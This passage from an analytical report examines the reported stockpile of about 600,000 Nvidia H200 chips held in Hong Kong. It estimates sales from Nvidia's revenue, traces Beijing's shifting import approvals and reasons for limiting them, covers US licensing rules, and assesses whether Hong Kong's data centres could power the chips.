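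More likely, Nvidia moved most of them to Hong Kong between August and November. According to the same Financial Times report, Chinese regulators were directing buyers towards the city, which gave Nvidia a reason to move the chips there. If so, the Financial Times and Reuters were largely describing the same chips a few months apart. TSMC could have made the other 100,000 in the meantime, or the difference could arise because both figures are rough estimates.

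The 500,000 may instead have stayed where they were, and the Hong Kong chips may have come from a separate supply. That would mean Nvidia or its partners had well over a million H200s for Chinese customers, roughly twice the number covered by the licences known from May. It seems unlikely that anyone would have built so many while Beijing was withholding approval.

### How many chips Nvidia had sold

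Nvidia's accounts can be used to check these claims without relying on anonymous sources. Inquisitr reports that, according to Nvidia, sales of the H200 and related chips in China brought in $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, which ended on 25 October. That was about 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter, which was $107.6 billion.

Converting revenue into a number of chips requires a price. Nvidia does not publish one for the H200, and large customers negotiate their own. Chips of this class have generally sold for tens of thousands of dollars, so the table uses assumed prices of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000. It also includes $9,000, the price per chip implied by some press accounts' valuation of the stockpile.

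| Assumed price per H200 | Chips sold for $2.4 billion | Equivalent share of the stockpile | Value of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 | 267,000 | 44% | $5.4 billion |
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 20% | $12 billion |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 13% | $18 billion |
| $40,000 | 60,000 | 10% | $24 billion |

Nvidia sold between 60,000 and 120,000 H200s to China in the quarter if each cost $20,000 to $40,000. The number may be lower, because the $2.4 billion includes "related" chips and may include other equipment sold with them. That revenue would account for all 600,000 chips in the stockpile only if they had sold for $4,000 each.

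Nvidia also made some sales in the previous quarter, which ServerNews puts at 1 per cent of data-centre revenue. If total data-centre revenue was no higher than in the latest quarter, those sales were at most about $1.1 billion, or 27,000 to 54,000 chips at the same prices. The previous quarter ended on 26 July, twelve days after Kessler's testimony. Either many of those chips left after he testified, or Kessler considered a few tens of thousands trivial compared with approvals for nearly 880,000.

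Sales over the two quarters total roughly 87,000 to 174,000 chips. Reuters' sources suggest that 30,000 to 50,000 of these reached the mainland, so 37,000 to 144,000 could still be in Hong Kong. Even the highest figure is less than 25% of the stockpile.

This suggests Nvidia still owned most of the chips in late October. A company normally records revenue when the customer takes control of the goods, and moving its own stock to a warehouse in another country does not count as a sale. The Financial Times' description of Nvidia "holding" 500,000 H200s in August also suggests this. Chinese customers could still have paid deposits, which Nvidia would not record as revenue until it delivered the chips.

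The estimate's weakest assumption is that the $2.4 billion includes every H200 sold for use in China. Customers in China and Hong Kong provided around $11 billion, or about 9.5 per cent, of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. That leaves $8.6 billion from other sales to those customers. Much of it may have come from products other than AI chips, or from chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad. But if Nvidia sold H200s to a server maker in Taiwan, for instance, and counted them as sales to Taiwan, more of the stockpile could belong to other companies than the estimate allows.

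### What the stockpile is worth

At the same assumed prices, 600,000 H200s would be worth $12 billion to $24 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in about $8.3 billion a week in the latest quarter, so the stockpile would equal about one and a half to three weeks of those sales. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

Some press accounts value the stockpile at $5.4 billion. That works out at $9,000 per chip:

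$5.4 billion ÷ 600,000 = $9,000

At $9,000 each, a complete set of eight chips would cost $72,000, less than the price of four chips at the bottom of the assumed range. Nvidia would have little reason to sell at that discount when buyers on the unofficial market are paying rising prices for H200 servers. The $9,000 price would also mean that Nvidia sold 267,000 H200s to China in a single quarter. That is nearly half the number BIS had approved by May, and it is hard to reconcile with the company's description of its shipments as "limited".

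The $5.4 billion might be closer to what the chips cost to make. Companies generally record unsold stock at cost, or at less if they no longer expect to recover that much, so the owner could have recorded the stockpile at far below its market price.

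## How Beijing decides which chips may enter, and why it holds most back

China does not appear to have published any rule on how a company gets approval to import the H200. *Government reportedly allows several Chinese firms to import of Nvidia H200* (2026), an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of government trade measures, lists a January approval only as something the government "reportedly" did, citing news outlets.

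### The reported procedure

Anonymous sources have described parts of the procedure to different news organisations. Together their accounts give five steps.

| Step | Who handles it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company says how many H200s it needs and why | Officials, department not named | two people, to The Information, July 2026 |
| The government approves the company as a buyer | Industry and commerce ministries | two people, to Reuters, January 2026 |
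| The government sets conditions | NDRC | one person, to Reuters, January 2026 |
| The government rules on each purchase | NDRC | Financial Times, August 2026 |
| The chips cross the border | Customs | three people, to Reuters, January 2026 |

Nobody described the whole sequence at once, and the accounts are months apart, so Beijing may have dropped or reordered some steps since January.

A company seeking H200s must state how many it wants and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times about The Information's reporting. The company must also explain why a Chinese-made chip would not do, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) in the South China Morning Post.

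A Reuters story of 30 January, carried by The Standard as *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, describes the ministries' roles. By August the NDRC was ruling on purchases one at a time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*, citing the Financial Times. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* describes the NDRC's control as covering all server orders, so a company probably cannot avoid it by buying complete machines from a manufacturer such as Lenovo.

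The NDRC can stop a company from ordering the chips, because large Chinese companies need the government's goodwill in many other matters. Customs officers can stop the chips at the border, whoever ordered them.

Chinese officials have said almost nothing on the record. On 29 January a reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm that China had approved the first H200 imports. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to the competent Chinese authorities, according to Bai's Global Times report, *中国已批准进口首批英伟达H200人工智能芯片?*. These are presumably the ministries and the NDRC, which did not answer Reuters in January. In July the Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang told Bloomberg that China's position on US chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation" of technology. Liu's statement did not mention any limit on imports.

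On 15 January, Nikkei Asia cited two people who said the central government was working on rules for the total volume of advanced AI chips that companies could buy abroad (Business Recorder, *China drafting purchase rules for Nvidia H200 chips, Nikkei Asia reports*, 2026). None of the later reports mentions that the government issued them.

### The H20 precedent

Beijing had already blocked the H20, an Nvidia chip with about a sixth of the H200's performance, without publishing a ban. In 2025 the Trump administration barred H20 sales to China and then allowed them again.

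On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator asked the company to explain the H20 chip's alleged security risks and submit evidence, under China's laws on network security, data security and personal information. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, referred to "vulnerabilities and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a device or control it. The regulator said US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and cited American experts as saying the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors.

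Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that, alongside the public summons, the authorities had sent private notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. These discouraged them from using the H20, most firmly for government and national security work. Sales then stopped. Huang later told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. By December, Reuters had reported that Beijing had barred both state-funded data centres and Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to *Alibaba, ByeDance Eager for H200 Chips*.

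Beijing shut out the H20 within weeks but has changed its mind about the H200 several times, probably because the H200 is harder to replace. Huawei and other Chinese companies already sold chips that rivalled the H20, but Reuters reported in January 2026 that those chips were still far behind the H200.

### A ban and an approval in the same month

In December 2025 the NDRC and the industry ministry began by calling in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asking them to forecast their demand for H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China weighs import limits on Nvidia's H200 after US export rules relaxed*, which cites The Information. Reuters' sources said that Chinese technology firms had ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion.

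In early January 2026, officials asked some companies to halt their H200 orders. Nusca (2026), in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, linked the request to a coming requirement to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg's sources, however, expected Beijing to approve H200s for commercial use within the quarter while barring them from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned enterprises, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

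On 13 January, the day BIS released its export rule, Chinese officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless necessary. That week customs authorities also told customs agents, the firms that handle import paperwork, that the chip could not enter China. Reuters attributed each claim to three sources in a story carried by The Standard, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. One source called the policy "basically a ban for now". The Information's *China Restricts Nvidia Chip Purchases to Special Circumstances* cited two people who said Beijing would approve purchases only in cases such as university research labs.

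But two weeks later, four people told Reuters that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that other companies were queuing for later approvals. One said officials had given the approvals while Huang was visiting China. A fifth person said the terms were too restrictive and customers were not yet turning the approvals into orders. The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidia's H200* includes all five accounts. Within days, Reuters reported that DeepSeek had also been approved. Huang told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia had received no such information and that he believed China was still finalising the licence.

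One possible condition was a compulsory share of Chinese chips. MLex's *China greenlights initial Nvidia H200 orders under 70:30 purchase ratio* (2026) reported that companies had to buy Nvidia and Chinese products in that proportion. If the ratio counted chips, 400,000 H200s would have obliged the buyers to take about 171,000 Chinese ones:

400,000 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 171,000

The number would be different if the ratio were based on money or computing power. Reuters described such a ratio only as a proposal officials had discussed, and its sources said the conditions were still undecided. MLex's account of a fixed rule therefore lacks support.

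Journalists used "approval" for several different things in January, so their reports conflict less than they seem to. In the week before Reuters' story, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had approval in principle to move to the next stage, according to Invezz's *China approves first imports of Nvidia's H200 AI chips during Huang's visit* (2026). Reuters then described permission to buy on terms that had not yet been set. Neither meant that customs would let in a particular shipment, so Beijing could approve more than 400,000 chips in January without any crossing the border.

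### US clearance, but no deliveries

In March Huang said Nvidia had clearance from both governments. A source at a Chinese company told Reuters that Nvidia had invited orders, but the source did not know whether Beijing had given final approval (Reuters, via LexisNexis).

On 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate committee that Nvidia had sold no H200s to Chinese companies because their government had not allowed the purchases, as The Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary* reports. The Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party's *People's Daily*, accused him of shifting the blame. Ni, in *英伟达H200芯片尚未交付,美商务部长“甩锅”中方*, cited unnamed insiders who said the main obstacle was a disagreement between the two sides over the terms of sale.

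In mid-May, three people told Reuters that none of the roughly ten Chinese firms with US clearance had received an H200. Beijing had told its technology companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's state visit to China that month, but Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company still did not know whether it could sell the chip there. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country" and left Chinese H200 sales out of its forecast.

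### The July quota and the August deliveries

The first sign of a real opening came on 8 July. The Information's *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* cited two people with direct knowledge who said that some of the country's biggest AI companies would be able to buy a small number. Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, summarises the terms:

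- The total could be fewer than 200,000 chips, less than half of what the companies had requested early in the year.
- Companies could use them only for training, and would use Chinese processors for inference.
- The chips could process only public data, which excluded sensitive material such as information about Chinese customers.

The South China Morning Post's own source confirmed that Beijing planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba, buy limited numbers of chips. The detailed terms come only from The Information. In November, Reuters repeated the 200,000 figure and the preference for Chinese chips in inference, but credited both to The Information.

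In mid-August the Financial Times, citing two people, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s and that a few other companies could soon get similar amounts, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the US-licensed chips outside the mainland, and it allowed them to use Hong Kong. The week before the report, Lenovo and other Nvidia partners had told Chinese customers that they could order H200 servers again.

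The reported amounts shrank as the chips came closer to delivery.

| Reported in 2026 | What Beijing allowed | People behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | no entry | three |
| 28 January | purchase of more than 400,000, on undecided terms | four |
| 8 July | purchase of perhaps fewer than 200,000, for training | two |
| mid-August | about 20,000 delivered to two companies | two |
| 5 November | about 10,000 each for "several" companies | one |

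The November figure, an estimated 30,000 to 50,000 chips in all, would use 15 to 25 per cent of a July quota of 200,000. If Beijing filled the rest of the quota from the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, 430,000 to 450,000 of them would still be waiting.

It is also unclear whether the quota limits how many chips companies buy or how many enter the mainland. The Information wrote about purchases, while the Financial Times distinguished chips for the mainland from chips for Hong Kong. If the quota covers purchases for both places, Beijing has approved buyers for at most a third of the stockpile.

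By November Beijing had still not approved large imports. Reuters' sources did not report any new procedure or mention a date for a decision.

### Does the policy protect Chinese chipmakers?

Reuters' sources said in January that the authorities had given no reasons for their instructions. The explanations since then have come from people close to the companies, outside analysts and American officials.

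The most common explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Lutnick told the Senate that China was trying to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". He had an interest in blaming Beijing for the delay, but the Financial Times' sources gave the same reason for keeping the chips off the mainland. Several reported terms also support this explanation, since Beijing would not need companies to explain why a Chinese chip was inadequate, or to buy Chinese chips alongside Nvidia's, if its only concern was whether the H200 was safe. In June it also drafted a $295 billion plan for domestic AI data centres, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, and Chinese chipmakers would presumably hope to supply them.

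Chinese chipmakers cannot meet the demand they already have. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds their chips neither plentiful nor powerful enough for the largest AI developers. A chipmaker that can sell everything it makes gains no extra sales this year if Beijing keeps out the H200.

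Protection could still bring benefits later. Chipmakers are more likely to expand if they expect to have customers in three years, and the software for Chinese chips improves when engineers have to use it. MERICS observes that smaller companies are already moving to Chinese suppliers and that the uncertainty helps those suppliers.

One large set of orders does not fit this explanation well. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, with a combined list price above $35 billion, as AsiaOne notes. The orders do not show that Beijing has agreed to the imports, but if it lets the cards in, it will be protecting Chinese chipmakers from the H200 while leaving much of the rest of the market open to Nvidia.

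### Dependence on a supplier Washington can cut off

In November, Reuters attributed Beijing's policy to a desire not to rely more heavily on American technology. Washington's reversals over the H20 and H200 give Beijing good reason to avoid that reliance. A Chinese company that planned its next model around either chip would have had to change its plans each time.

This explains why Beijing would refuse to build its AI industry on a continuing supply of H200s, but it is a less convincing reason to leave finished chips in a warehouse. H200s would keep working if Washington blocked further sales, so a government that feared a cut-off might import as many as it could beforehand. Chinese chipmakers could then use the extra time to catch up.

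Beijing could answer that dependence lies mostly in the software. Companies that received 600,000 more Nvidia chips would write more code for CUDA and find it harder to leave Nvidia when the chips wore out. That worry is reasonable, but both it and the wish to protect Chinese suppliers are reasons to make sure Chinese chips have users, so the import record can't show which one motivates Beijing.

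### Security fears

Security is the only motive that an official document supports, although that document is about the H20. Tang (2025) covered the regulator's summons in the Associated Press article *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Beijing had also cited cybersecurity as a reason to be wary of admitting American chips.

Some of the reported restrictions are consistent with security concerns. Beijing would keep the H200 out of the armed forces, government agencies and critical infrastructure, where a hidden shutdown switch would do the most damage. The ban on customer data would limit what a compromised chip could leak.

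Security concerns probably influence who may use the chips and for what, but they do not explain the limits on quantity. If officials believed that the H200 had a backdoor, they would have little reason to allow ByteDance and Tencent 10,000 each. Keeping the chips in Hong Kong does not remove the risk either. Somebody who could switch off a chip in Shanghai could do the same in Hong Kong, and a mainland company using chips there would have to send its data out of the mainland.

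### Bargaining with Washington

Reuters suggested in January that Beijing might be holding back approval as a tactic in talks with Washington. When Beijing approved some imports later that month, Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted the move as a sign of warmer relations before a visit by Trump, then planned for April. Trivium China argued in July that limited imports would let Trump claim a success while Beijing conceded little.

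Trump's visit to China in May was the obvious time for Beijing to approve the H200 if it was holding the chip back for a deal. Nvidia's chief executive was there too, and about ten buyers had US clearance, but Beijing gave no approval that Nvidia could rely on. The July opening came roughly two months later and was small.

China's commerce ministry said Vice Premier He Lifeng held a video call with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer on 6 November, the day after Reuters reported the stockpile. Leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies were due to meet in Shenzhen later that month. Nothing in the reporting connects the call with the H200, though the timing would suit a negotiator with something to offer.

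The chips in Hong Kong also give Beijing less leverage than their number suggests. Washington keeps the duty it has already collected on any that came by the licensed route. If Beijing keeps blocking imports, Washington would lose only the duty on later sales, and Nvidia would suffer most.

A more plausible explanation is that Beijing dislikes the terms of sale. In January, experts told the Global Times that Washington wanted everything its own way and that this was unacceptable to China (Li and Li, *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态 ,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*). Beijing may not want Chinese companies to give the US government the details about customers and remote users that the January rule requires. But this objection cannot be decisive, because ByteDance and Tencent have presumably accepted the same terms for the chips they received.

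### The shortage that forced a partial opening

A shortage of computing power weighed against these reasons for refusal. The Information's sources said the July approvals would help offset it. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" and give Chinese chipmakers time to develop better products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the newspaper that domestic chips were unlikely to close the gap soon.

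By August, competition with American laboratories had added to the pressure. Beijing relaxed its restrictions so that major Chinese developers could keep building advanced models, according to Financial Times sources cited in The Asia Business Daily's *China Allows Import of Nvidia H200 Chips to Mainland*. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the same Financial Times report mentions Chinese companies' efforts to respond to Anthropic's Mythos 5. Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, had recently released K3, a model that performed very close to the leading American systems. Beijing evidently worried that its companies would fall behind again, though it could have taken K3 as proof that they were managing without more H200s.

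Even the Chinese chip industry was divided over imports. MERICS reports that Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that importing advanced chips could relieve pressure on AI research. His association represents the companies that the restrictions are supposed to protect, so his view carries more weight than the same remark from a buyer.

The evidence suggests that Beijing limits imports mainly to protect its domestic industry, and that it decides how far to relax the limits based on the shortage. This explains the reported conditions and the small numbers. It also fits the timing of the July opening, which came during a shortage rather than at a summit.

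### Why limit the chips to training

Trivium China argues that a quota for training chips lets Beijing help AI developers where Chinese chips are weakest while reserving the rest of the market for Chinese suppliers. The technical differences between training and inference support this argument.

Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Thousands of chips have to work together, usually running code written for Nvidia's platform, and moving that code in the middle of a project could take more time than the new chips save.

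Inference is easier than training to move to Chinese chips. A company can run copies of the finished model on many separate groups of chips, so engineers adapt the model to a Chinese processor once and then add machines as the number of users grows. If the Chinese chips are slower than H200s, the company can buy more of them, though this takes more money and electricity. Chinese laboratories were increasingly using domestic chips for inference in August, while most still trained on Nvidia's, according to the Jerusalem Post.

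Reserving inference for domestic chips also gives Chinese chipmakers a market that grows as more people use AI. Few companies train the largest models, but any business that offers an AI service needs chips to run it.

The restriction to public data also makes the chips more useful for training than for inference. Developers can train a model largely on published text and computer code, but an inference chip has to process whatever users type, which may include medical questions, company documents or bank details. A chip barred from handling customer information is of little use for a public chatbot, even without a separate ban on inference.

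### How companies could evade the limit, and how officials could enforce it

An H200 has no setting that restricts it to training. A company could train a model at night and use the same chips to answer customers' questions during the day.

Training and inference also overlap in ordinary work. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model writes many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the parameters to favour the better ones. Writing those answers is inference. Developers also use existing models to produce training material for new ones. Enforcing the limit literally would forbid a normal part of training, but allowing all such work would leave companies plenty of room to stretch the definition.

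Companies could also defeat the purpose of the limit while obeying it. Suppose a company trains its models on 10,000 older Nvidia chips and then receives 10,000 H200s. It can move all its training to the H200s and use the older chips for inference. The company uses the H200s only for training, which Beijing allows, but it now has 10,000 more Nvidia chips for inference and needs fewer Chinese ones. To prevent this, the NDRC would have to control how the company uses all its Nvidia chips, including those it bought years ago.

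Beijing can control the number of imported chips much more easily than their use. Customs officers can count chips at the border, and the NDRC can compare deliveries with the purchases it approved. Invoices would also show whether companies had complied with a rule to buy Chinese chips in proportion to their imports, although a company could leave the Chinese chips unused.

Officials could use network records to check whether companies use the chips for training or inference. Chips in a training cluster exchange most of their data with one another, while an inference service steadily receives and answers outside requests. Beijing could also require companies to keep their H200s in data centres with no connection to consumer products. None of the reports describes such inspections.

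The prospect of further approvals may do more to make companies comply. Because the NDRC rules on each purchase, a company that has 10,000 H200s and wants another 10,000 has a strong reason to respect the terms. Approving small batches would preserve that incentive, because a company that received its whole allowance at once would have less to lose. The NDRC has less influence over buyers on the unofficial market, who never asked it for permission and may not plan to.

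## Why the chips wait in Hong Kong, and whether they could run there

A company can bring H200 chips into Hong Kong without import approval from Beijing, because Article 116 of the Basic Law, the Chinese statute that serves as the city's constitution, makes Hong Kong a separate customs territory. Article 114 makes it a free port, with no tariffs unless a law provides otherwise. The company needs Beijing's approval only to send the chips on to the mainland, where customs officers can stop them at the border.

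Nvidia needs a US licence to send an H200 to Hong Kong, just as it does for Shanghai, because US export controls no longer treat the city separately from the mainland. Until 2020, BIS counted Hong Kong as a separate destination, with easier terms than the mainland for many goods. Trump ordered an end to this treatment in July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and BIS stopped listing Hong Kong separately that December. The January 2026 rule on H200 licences doesn't name Hong Kong, but *A Mixed Bag of Chips* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, takes the rule's references to China to include it.

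Hong Kong has counted as China under US export rules since 2020, so a chip sent there needed a licence whoever owned the data centre. The Next Web therefore seems mistaken in suggesting that a Hong Kong data centre would have been a loophole if BIS had not clarified on 31 May that its licence requirement applies to Chinese-owned companies worldwide.

### Does the last leg need new US permission?

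The January rule keeps the presumption of denial for "transfers (in-country)". The rule does not define the term, but BIS's general export regulations define it as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. Hong Kong and the mainland are one country under US export rules, so moving a chip from a Hong Kong warehouse to Shenzhen is a transfer only if its end use or end user also changes.

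The answer therefore depends on what each licence allows. If BIS licensed a shipment for Tencent's data centre on the mainland, and Hong Kong was only a stop on the way, Tencent should need no further US approval, because the user and the use have not changed since the chips left the United States.

It is less clear whether Tencent could move the chips to the mainland after installing them in Hong Kong. The user would be the same, but a BIS licence covers only the transaction described in the application, and for H200s the exporter has to describe the physical security at the recipient. Moving them to a new building would make that description out of date, so a careful company would ask BIS to amend the licence first. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the US licences also cover use in Hong Kong. This suggests that BIS did not tie the chips to a single mainland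 address, although it doesn't show that companies may move them freely afterwards.

The clearest problem is a change of buyer. If BIS licensed 50,000 chips for Alibaba and Beijing then allowed a different company to import them, that company would be a new end user. BIS would review the change under a presumption of denial, so Beijing's approval alone would not release the chips. This could matter a great deal for the stockpile, because the NDRC reportedly approves purchases one at a time and does not have to choose the buyers BIS licensed.

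BIS keeps licences confidential, so nobody outside the government and the companies can tell which of these situations applies to most of the 600,000 chips.

### A normal place to store chips

Hong Kong was an obvious place to put the H200s because so much of China's chip trade already passes through it. The city handles more than half of China's chip imports, about $124 billion worth between January and May 2026, or around $820 million a day, according to The Next Web. Even at the price reported in January, the whole stockpile would be worth $16 billion, equal to only about 20 days of that trade.

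Hong Kong is a free port, so importers pay no duty or sales tax while goods sit in a warehouse. Distributors can keep stock in the city and send it across the border to factories as orders arrive, and trucks reach Shenzhen within hours. The main difference between the H200s and ordinary chip stock is that the H200s have no delivery date.

Nobody has publicly said where in Hong Kong the chips are. Reuters' sources, in the story carried by AsiaOne, named no warehouse, district or logistics company. Space for them would not be hard to find. Even if all the chips are already in servers, eight to a server, there would be 75,000 boxes to store. If each box takes up one square metre and they are stacked three high, they would cover 25,000 square metres, not counting aisles, which is the area of three or four football pitches.

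If the chips have not yet been built into servers, they would be harder to use in Hong Kong. The city has little large-scale manufacturing left, and sending the chips to a mainland factory for assembly would require the import approval they lack. A company that wants to run H200s in Hong Kong would do better to buy finished servers from a manufacturer such as Lenovo.

### Permission to use the chips in Hong Kong

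In August 2026 Chinese regulators told companies that they could ship H200s to Hong Kong and use them there, according to a Financial Times report that The Standard relayed. Beijing does not appear to have published this guidance. The other accounts, including one by Goel (2026) in India's Business Standard, all rely on the same report.

Engineers on the mainland would not have to move, because they can log in to computers in Hong Kong over network links, as TechRepublic notes. Remote access works especially well for training, the use Beijing had reportedly approved in July. A team copies its training data to the data centre, starts the job and may let it run for weeks, so a few milliseconds of delay on the line to Beijing hardly matter.

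The guidance is odd if it is meant to protect Chinese chipmakers. A ByteDance team that trains a model on H200s in Hong Kong needs fewer Huawei chips, just as it would if the H200s were in Beijing. Keeping the chips offshore protects Huawei only to the extent that companies can't find anywhere in Hong Kong to run them.

Companies short of computing power could not work out how to run the chips in Hong Kong, a person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times, according to TechRepublic. The person called this "a dilemma" and hoped that Beijing would gradually loosen its control. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that Hong Kong "can't power them".

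### How much power the stockpile needs

An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. For the whole stockpile, that gives:

600,000 chips ÷ 8 = 75,000 servers

75,000 servers × 10 kilowatts = 750 megawatts

The chips alone would use 420 megawatts, so a calculation based only on their rated power leaves out more than 40 per cent of the load. One megawatt can power 100 servers, or 800 chips.

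The servers would usually draw somewhat less than 750 megawatts, but a data centre has to reserve enough power for full load. That figure also leaves out cooling, electrical losses and the switches that connect the servers. If cooling and losses add 30 to 50 per cent, a reasonable assumption for a hot and humid city, the stockpile would need 975 to 1,125 megawatts from the grid.

Data-centre companies generally state their capacity as the power available to the computers, excluding cooling, so 750 megawatts is the right figure to compare with theirs. The property company CBRE counted 687 megawatts of live capacity in Hong Kong in early 2026 (*2026 Asia Pacific Data Centre Trends & Outlook*, 2026). Its rival Knight Frank forecast 645 megawatts for 2026 and 713 for 2027 (*Data Centres Global Forecast Report*, 2026). TechRepublic puts the figure at about 581.

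A market-research summary, *Hong Kong Data Center Market Trends and Investment Opportunities 2026-2031* (2026), gives a far higher estimate of 1,090 megawatts for 2026. This is probably too high, or it counts something different, because the city aims to double live capacity to more than 1,100 megawatts by 2030, according to China Money Network's *Hong Kong’s Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026). That target implies a present capacity of roughly 550 megawatts, close to the lower estimates.

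If the property companies are right, the stockpile would need more power than all of Hong Kong's data centres together now provide to their computers. Banks, cloud companies and other tenants already use most of that power.

### How many H200s could find a place

In practice, therefore, vacant data-centre capacity limits how many of the chips could run in Hong Kong. CBRE reports that newer data centres in the city are typically 10 to 15 per cent vacant, and older ones often more. If that share of the city's 687 megawatts were free, the 69 to 103 megawatts would be enough for 55,000 to 82,000 H200s.

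Some of that space would be unsuitable. Most of Hong Kong's data centres can supply and cool only 5 to 15 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds servers. CBRE says AI work needs 40 kilowatts or more.

That standard is stricter than the H200 requires. An eight-chip server draws 10 kilowatts, so it fits in a 15-kilowatt rack, and the fast NVLink connections between its chips are all inside the server. The operator would leave the rest of the rack empty. This can work, but it wastes floor space and spreads a training cluster over a larger area, with longer cables between servers. A rack limited to 5 kilowatts cannot run the server at full load. The plug-in version of the H200 would be easier to place, because a company could put one or two cards in an ordinary server.

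The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Each row uses 10 kilowatts per server.

| Assumption | Power for H200 servers | Chips it could run | Share of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15% of 687 MW is vacant, and half of that suits H200s | 34–52 MW | 27,000–41,000 | 5–7% |
| 10–15% of 687 MW is vacant, and all of it suits H200s | 69–103 MW | 55,000–82,000 | 9–14% |
| 10–15% of 1,090 MW is vacant, and all of it suits H200s | 109–164 MW | 87,000–131,000 | 15–22% |

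The first two rows, which are the more realistic, suggest that Hong Kong could run between 5 and 14 per cent of the stockpile without new buildings. Even the unusually high capacity estimate leaves more than three-quarters of the chips without power.

The true share could be higher if Chinese companies made room in data centres they already use. Tencent or Alibaba, for example, might move ordinary cloud work to the mainland and install H200s in its place. Another 55,000 chips could run for every 10 per cent of the city's capacity cleared this way. But H200 buyers also have to compete with other tenants for vacant space. CBRE describes growing demand from banks, cloud companies and mainland technology firms, and expects vacancy to fall over the next 12 to 18 months.

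These numbers help explain why the Financial Times' source was frustrated. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent received would need about 25 megawatts, which they could probably find in Hong Kong. But the newspaper reported that US licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips. A company using its full allowance would need 125 megawatts, more than all the vacant capacity in the table's second row.

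### Is electricity really the obstacle?

Running the stockpile would strain Hong Kong's power system but not overwhelm it. CLP, the power company that serves Kowloon, the New Territories and most of the outlying islands, sold 35,760 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 4,080 megawatts. The 75,000 servers alone would add 18 per cent to that average, or about a quarter with cooling. Air conditioning pushes demand well above the average on summer days, so the stockpile would be a smaller share of peak demand.

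An extra quarter is still a lot for one group of customers, and Hong Kong already buys part of its electricity from outside. *For Hong Kong to succeed in AI, energy cannot be an afterthought* (Xu, 2026) puts the recent annual shortfall at more than 1,500 kilowatt-hours per person. For a population of about 7.5 million, that is at least 11,000 gigawatt-hours. The stockpile's servers would use another 6,570 gigawatt-hours a year at full load, not counting cooling.

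Hong Kong does not need to find that much electricity now, because it has nowhere to install most of the servers. The 5 to 14 per cent that could fit would draw at most about 100 megawatts, or 2.5 per cent of CLP's average load, and the data centres that would house them already have electrical connections. CBRE rates Hong Kong's power constraints as medium, below those of Singapore and South Korea, but its construction costs as high. Elsewhere in the same report, CBRE says the city's power and buildings are both inadequate for companies that rent out AI chips. The city seems to lack data centres with enough power in the right place more than it lacks electricity overall.

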